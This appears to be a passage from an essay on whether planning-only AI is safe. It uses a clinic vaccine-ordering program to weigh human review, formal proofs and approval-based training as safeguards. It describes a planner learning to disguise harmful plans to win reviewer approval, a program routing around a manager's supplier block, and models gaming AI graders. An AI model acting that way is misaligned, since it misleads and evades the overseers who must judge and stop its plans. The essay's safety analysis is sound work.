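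How much success a planner must give up for safety still depends on the world. If the safe plans are less likely to work, a planner that insists on them will fail more often. If no plan for a goal is safe, any attempt at it is dangerous, whatever the planner is like. Between these cases, the outcome depends on which plans are available and how much success the planner will give up for safety.

One reply is to accept this but compare the planner to a door between two equal containers of gas. If someone slides the door shut, neither side will end up with more than 55% of the particles, and the obvious explanation is that hardly any arrangements of the particles are so uneven. Someone could in principle move the door so quickly and precisely that particles got through in only one direction, but nobody closes doors like that, so the possibility doesn't undermine the explanation. The prevalence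 of dangerous plans might explain an AI disaster in the same way, if real planners' choice of plans depends as little on safety as the closing of an ordinary door depends on where the particles are.

The comparison can't show whether they do, which is a question about *k*. Language models give some reason for optimism, since they learn from human writing and can be asked for the plan a person would choose. But nobody has written a successful plan for emulating a brain, and if developers select plans more and more strongly for success, the plans may come to resemble human ones less.

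Ngo raised a related difficulty in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. He pointed out that its argument about curing cancer has the same form if one substitutes beating a chess grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company or taking over the galaxy. He thought it clearly failed for chess and probably failed for the Riemann hypothesis, so if the argument holds for cancer, it must be because of something other than its form. Another commenter answered that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it is connected to the rest of the world. Ngo replied that this still left open where the danger begins. By the commenter's standard, keeping a clinic supplied with vaccine is a safe request, but the ambitious projects for which people would most want a superhuman planner remain doubtful.

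### What an independent decision adds

Defenders of planning-only AI can accept much of this. They need only claim that somebody else makes a decision before a plan takes effect, and that this decision would stop a bad plan. They don't have to claim that the planner is free of optimisation, or even that most of its plans are harmless.

This answers Yudkowsky's DNA sequence example. The person who retypes the sequence into an email decides nothing, because they can't tell what it will do. A biologist who could predict its effects and had the authority to delete it would be a real safeguard. The conditions for such a safeguard are close to those Hart and Honoré set for a decision that breaks the chain of causation. The person must be free to refuse, must actually consider the plan, and must know enough about what it will do. Most of what the person knows about the plan comes from the planner's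 text, so it also matters that nobody has optimised that text to win approval.

The remark about the shell command has a similar answer. Somebody has to type the command, and an organisation can control who can do so. The remark does show that the protection comes only from this control, not from anything inside the planner, so a planner that was safe in one office may be dangerous in another. As Gwern notes, people can also misuse a tool AI that is otherwise safe. For example, a manager who wants to ruin the vaccine will approve the line about the refrigerator because they understand it.

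Commercial pressure and convenience both tend to weaken the decision over time. Drexler warns that if developers compete for users, the most successful advisers may be those whose advice is most appealing, just as the news stories that attract most attention are often false. A planner could then become manipulative without anyone intending it. Yudkowsky observed in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that most software runs without human approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture automatically, because getting human advice would take too much effort or add too little. For the same reason, a manager who has approved forty sensible orders in a row may well let the machine send the next one by itself.

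So the argument survives in a different form at each extreme. If plans are as vague as version A, the planner's text can do little harm by itself, but the whole arrangement is safe only if the executor is. A human assistant may well be safe. An AI agent would need its own safety argument, perhaps based on a budget and a list of permitted actions, and having its instructions written by another AI would not strengthen that argument.

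If plans are as detailed as version C, not acting no longer makes the planner safe. The remaining argument for safety is that the person with the start button can protect everyone else from a bad plan by understanding it and refusing to run it. Once the plan is running, that protection is gone unless somebody can still stop it in time. The clinic's pharmacist could quickly read version C and see what it would order at any count. But a program for building a factory might be a million lines long, and if it searched as version D does, even its author wouldn't know what it would do.

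## What people can check in a fully specified plan

The pharmacist can judge version C quickly because everything it might do is written down before the first order goes out. A fully detailed plan can protect people in four ways. They can read it, and they can prove that it will or won't do certain things. It doesn't run until somebody decides to start it. While it runs, the planner gets no feedback, so it can't change the plan to get around an obstacle. Version D, which compares schedules every morning, is also fully specified but doesn't offer all four protections.

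### Reading the branches

How much protection reading gives depends on the plan's length. Suppose that every action can lead to any of *k* observations, that the plan lists each branch separately, and that a reviewer has time to read *N* actions. The longest plan the reviewer can finish has

log_*k*(1 + (*k* − 1)*N*)

steps, rounded down. Ten actions a minute is fast for anyone who is thinking about what they read, and at that pace a forty-hour week covers 24,000 actions. That is enough for a plan of 14 steps with two possible observations, or 5 steps with ten. A twenty-step plan with two observations would take one person about 44 weeks. Ten people sharing a week's work could manage only three more steps in the case of two observations and one more in the case of ten, and none of them would have read the whole plan.

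Most programs are much shorter than this because their branches join up again. The programs that Foerster and colleagues' system wrote for working through a screen averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, which would take about twenty minutes to read at the same pace. But if 40 two-way branches follow one another, there are 2⁴⁰ possible routes, about a trillion, and someone who has read every line has thought about hardly any of those routes. For example, an instruction to close cookie banners looks harmless to a reader, and it did damage only when an attacker's advertisement led the interpreter to it.

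Someone who reads version D learns no more about its future orders than its writer learned by writing it. Readers can also run it on invented figures, but this only shows what it would order in the situations they think to test. Version D therefore loses most of the benefit of being readable.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A proof can cover situations that nobody has listed. With 0 to 50 doses used each week, a twenty-week winter has 51²⁰ (about 10³⁴) possible patterns of use. A short argument shows that version C keeps the stock between 200 and 400 in all of them.

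The first Monday's count is 400. If a Monday's count is between 300 and 400, version C calls for no order and patients use at most 50 doses, so the next count is between 250 and 400. If the count is between 250 and 299, stock can't fall below 200 before the order arrives, and the order brings the next count to between 350 and 400. Every Monday's count is therefore between 250 and 400, and stock stays within the range all week.

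Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has that property.

No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever order more than 400 doses. If one could, somebody could use it to find out whether any unrelated program *P* will ever finish. They would write a new program that runs *P* with all ordering disabled and then orders 500 doses. The new program would order more than 400 doses exactly when *P* finishes, so the checker's answer would also reveal whether *P* finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

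The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but people can still prove things about a particular program, as in the argument about version C. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists much larger successes, including CompCert, a realistic compiler for the C language. A checker can also avoid the theorem by sometimes answering "I can't tell". The clinic could refuse any program that gets this answer, though it would then refuse some harmless ones too.

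Better still, the planner could be required to supply the proof. Checking a proof is routine, even though finding one can be very hard. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) recommends this approach for code written by AI. It doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because a small program rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Some properties of version D are as easy to prove as those of version C. For example, it will never order more than 400 doses in a day, because line 1 lists no schedule with a larger order. But nobody could prove that it keeps the stock in range, because it might not. Suppose the stock is at 200 after four weeks without a patient, so the formula in line 2 predicts no use. A schedule with no orders then has no predicted days outside the range, and if it comes first on the list, version D picks it. The next patient brings the stock down to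 199, which is below the range.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs about real software required too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

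The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes an input to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that the programs at 239 entry points exit normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all.

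*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives an average of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. While writing the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that random tests had missed. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of its allotted memory.

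Nobody will read 180 million lines. In the late 1970s, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against verifying programs at all on similar grounds. People trust a mathematical proof, they said, because other mathematicians read it, use it and look for mistakes, and nobody would do that for the long and tedious proofs that programs need. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, observes that AI has made some assurance more necessary, because agents write programs that people don't understand. Kleppmann's point about the small checker largely answers the old objection. People have to trust the checker and read the statement that Claude proved, but they don't have to read the proof.

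### What a proof leaves out

The statement may guarantee less than people hope, because "exits normally" is a modest requirement. If a planner mistyped line 2 of version C as "order 4,000 - x doses", the program would never crash, but it would order more than nine times as much vaccine as the refrigerator should hold. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make this point about AI-written proofs in general. Such proofs are very good at finding bugs, but each covers only its own model and specification, and as proofs become easier to produce, most of the difficulty moves to deciding what to prove. Claude also proved a more demanding result, that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard. That was possible because engineers had already written the standard, and nobody has written one for "doesn't harm the clinic".

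A proof also depends on the software and hardware beneath the program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack with random inputs on another version of zlib, which had a correctness proof in the language Lean. The proof did not cover the Lean runtime, the software that supports Lean programs while they run, and the attack exposed a memory error there. Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries avoid part of this problem because they are about the compiled machine instructions, so a faulty compiler can't invalidate them. They still assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about an entire Linux process on the more common x86 processors, and gives the same reason for working with machine instructions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification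 is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about such work but warns that people mean many different things when they call a system formally verified.

The argument about version C depends on three assumptions: the scanner counts correctly, patients use no more than 50 doses a week, and the supplier delivers within seven days. Even a proof that covered the computer's circuits couldn't establish any of these. But the pharmacist knows exactly what to check, and a short list of assumptions about the world is easier to monitor than a program.

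A proof helps guard against a harmful plan if people can specify the harm in advance, in terms the machine uses. The clinic could accept only programs that come with a proof that the cooling stays on. This would rule out any program with a line that turns it off, however the planner had disguised that line. A planner that designs DNA sequences would have to supply a proof that each sequence is harmless to people, but nobody knows how to state that mathematically.

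### A planner that learns nothing

A planner that gets no feedback can't find out that the pharmacist has become suspicious, or try something else after its first attempt fails. It can prepare for interference by writing a branch, such as "if the usual supplier has blocked the account, order from the next one", but that branch has to be in the text, where a reader or checker may find it.

Version D can have the same effect without any such line. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a batch of vaccine, and the manager blocks the clinic's account with its usual supplier to stop further deliveries. Under version C, the orders fail. Version D treats the supplier as closed and looks for the best schedule among the other nine, so the orders continue. This bypasses the manager's block, though nothing in version D refers to managers and its author may never have imagined a recall.

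The author of version D still gets no feedback. But part of the planning now happens in the program, which reads new figures every morning, so the protection is gone. The consequences are mild here because version D can only order vaccine, and unplugging the machine will stop it. A program that searched over a wider range of actions could find more ways round an obstacle.

### Deciding to start

Version D keeps the remaining protection, since it orders nothing until the manager starts it. But the manager decides only once for all 140 later searches, so the decision protects the clinic only as far as the manager can foresee what Version D will select in those searches.

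Gwern objects to relying on such decisions because people check less as they come to trust a system. A good record justifies some trust, but less than it seems to. If one plan in a thousand contains a disastrous line, the chance that the first 500 are all fine is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%, so a manager who stops reading after 500 good plans may have learned very little about the danger. A proof checker avoids this problem because it examines every plan the same way.

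Reviewers can also affect what the planner writes. If developers train a planner only to produce plans that seem likely to work, many of its plans will be ones nobody wants to run. Rewarding plans that reviewers approve instead will teach the planner to write plans that look good to reviewers. For example, an AI might keep proposing to save electricity by switching off a clinic's refrigerator. If reviewers reject "turn off the cooling" but sometimes accept "enter low-power mode", training on their decisions will make the second wording more common, even if nothing in the planner represents the idea of deceiving anyone.

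A model can win approval without being safe. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares how often language models win blind comparisons with their scores on clinical safety criteria. Some of the most preferred models had negative average scores for both harmlessness and accuracy, while some much safer ones ranked considerably lower in preference. A developer who selected the most popular model could therefore easily end up with a dangerous one, though this doesn't establish that training on approval made any model less safe.

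Replacing the human reviewer with a model may not help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 from 1 to 5, with about six minutes for each. One researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and found that some came from misreading. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences they were strongly confident in after the discussion.

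The final test contains 92 pairs in which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agreed with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. A reviewer with that habit would be a poor judge of a plan that does exactly what the manager asked but ruins the vaccine. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with people, since Fable 5 already agreed 69% of the time on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

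The test measures agreement with researchers, not whether the research would have succeeded. A commenter on the *TASTE* post also doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test's research proposals leave most of the work to whoever carries them out, whereas a reviewer can run version C on last winter's figures in seconds and see whether the clinic would have run short. Low scores on TASTE are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would spot a wrong number in a short program. They are more relevant to a plan to build a factory, because nobody can rehearse the whole project and the reviewer has to judge whether the approach is sound.
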